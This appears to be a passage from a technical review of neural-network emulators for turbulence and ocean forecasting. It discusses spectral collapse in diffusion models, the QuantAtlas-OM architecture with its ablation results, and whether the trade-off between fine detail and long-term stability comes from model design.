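Diffusion models avoid the blur that comes from predicting an average, but they can lose fine detail in another way. During training, such a model learns to recover maps from which noise has hidden more and more. The noise is equally strong at every wavenumber and the signal is not. Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Lazy Diffusion*, calculate what follows for turbulence, whose energy falls as a power of wavenumber. If a share q of the original energy remains and the rest is noise, a wave with energy S has a signal-to-noise ratio of

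S q/(1 − q)

Suppose the energy falls as 1/k³ from a value of 1 at k = 1. When noise makes up 1 per cent of the mixture, the signal-to-noise ratio is 99 for the longest wave and 0.1 for the wave with k = 10. The fine waves are lost in the noise almost as soon as any is added, so the network gets few examples from which to learn them. Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay call this spectral collapse.

Their first remedy is to add the noise later, by making the rate of noising grow as a power γ of the noising time τ, which runs from 0 to 1. About a third of the noise arrives in the last fifth of the process when γ = 1, and about three-quarters when γ = 5. If q = exp(−10τ^(γ+1)), the wave with k = 10 falls below the noise after 1 per cent of the process when γ = 1 and after 22 per cent when γ = 5.

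Next, they retrain the network, starting from its existing weights, to turn a moderately noisy map into a clean one in a single step. Forecasts then take much less computation and avoid the many small denoising steps in which fine detail can degrade. They also add noise to the input state, with a typical size of 1.5 times the expected one-step error, so that about half of these disturbances are larger than the errors expected in a rollout. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had tried noise in 2023 without success, but they added it to the training targets, which does not train a network to handle faulty inputs.

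Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay applied the method to simulated two-dimensional turbulence and to surface currents in the Gulf of Mexico, on a grid of about 8 km and over 1,000 days. They report more realistic spectra and stable rollouts in both. The noise schedule usually used in diffusion models caused this loss of detail, and changing the schedule corrected it.

### Coarse and fine grids in the ocean

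Smoothing is more harmful in ocean models than in atmospheric models, because most of the ocean's kinetic energy is in eddies and fronts only tens of kilometres across. These span a few cells on a quarter-degree grid. According to *QuantAtlas-OM* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a network that computes on a coarse internal grid discards the eddies, while one that computes on a fine grid amplifies small errors in their positions until the large-scale flow breaks down.

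In a comparison of twelve forecasting methods over 120 days, some networks lost fine-scale detail and another became unstable. In the Kuroshio, the strong current off Japan, a U-Net kept 0.2 per cent of the energy at wavelengths between 100 and 250 km, and a Fourier neural operator kept 8 per cent. A residual network ended with a typical error of 380 metres per second, for currents that reach about 2 metres per second. All these networks covered the 120 days in only twelve steps of ten days.

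Wu and colleagues' proposed model, QuantAtlas-OM, does most of its computation at a quarter of the grid resolution in each direction. A single bypass carries fine features from the input straight to the last layers, which realign them with the updated large-scale flow. The next table compares the model with altered versions after 120 days in the Kuroshio. The correlation measures how well the predicted departures from the average currents match the true ones.

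| Version | Correlation with the truth | Energy kept at 100–250 km |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.66 | 44% |
| Without the bypass | 0.42 | 9% |
| With extra connections at intermediate resolutions | 0.31 | 16% |

The bypass clearly preserves detail. The evidence that detailed models blow up is weaker, because these versions vary the connections and none does its main computation on the fine grid. The version with extra connections lost accuracy, but it also lost energy, so it isn't an example of a detailed model that blows up.

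The full model also loses detail. In forecasts from a single starting date, it kept 57 per cent of the energy in this range in the Gulf Stream and 86 per cent in the Agulhas Current off South Africa. The average correlations there were only 0.39 and 0.35, so many of the eddies are probably realistic in size but in the wrong place. That may be good enough for simulating the ocean's climate, but not for forecasting.

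### A law or a product of design

Some of the conflict between stability and detail is unavoidable. Any model on a finite grid has to remove the energy that arrives at its shortest waves, so it can't be accurate down to the grid spacing. Any model of a chaotic system must also let some errors grow. Ainslie and colleagues point out that an emulator whose eigenvalues all lay below 1 would be too diffusive to be accurate.

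These constraints don't rule out a stable network that keeps fine detail. Conventional simulators run for centuries with a diffusion term that mostly affects the shortest waves, and a network could in principle do the same. The failures described here depended on particular choices. The small Aurora went from stable to unstable when its prediction target changed, the diffusion emulators lost detail because of their noise schedule, and SFNO stayed bounded on a finer internal grid. The AIFS pair shows that a sharper model can be less stable than a smoother one of the same design. Sharpness need not bring instability, though, since FourCastNet 3 learned from a similar loss and had a steady spectrum over the same weeks in which the AIFS ensemble broke down.

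The evidence therefore suggests that the trade-off between detail and stability comes from model design rather than a fundamental law, though no experiment here demonstrates full detail and long-term stability together in a global model at a quarter of a degree. Aurora stayed bounded for two years, but the test used can't detect blur. FourCastNet 3 was tested for blur, but over at most 60 days. A two-year rollout scored against both an upper and a lower limit on small-scale energy would test for detail and stability together.
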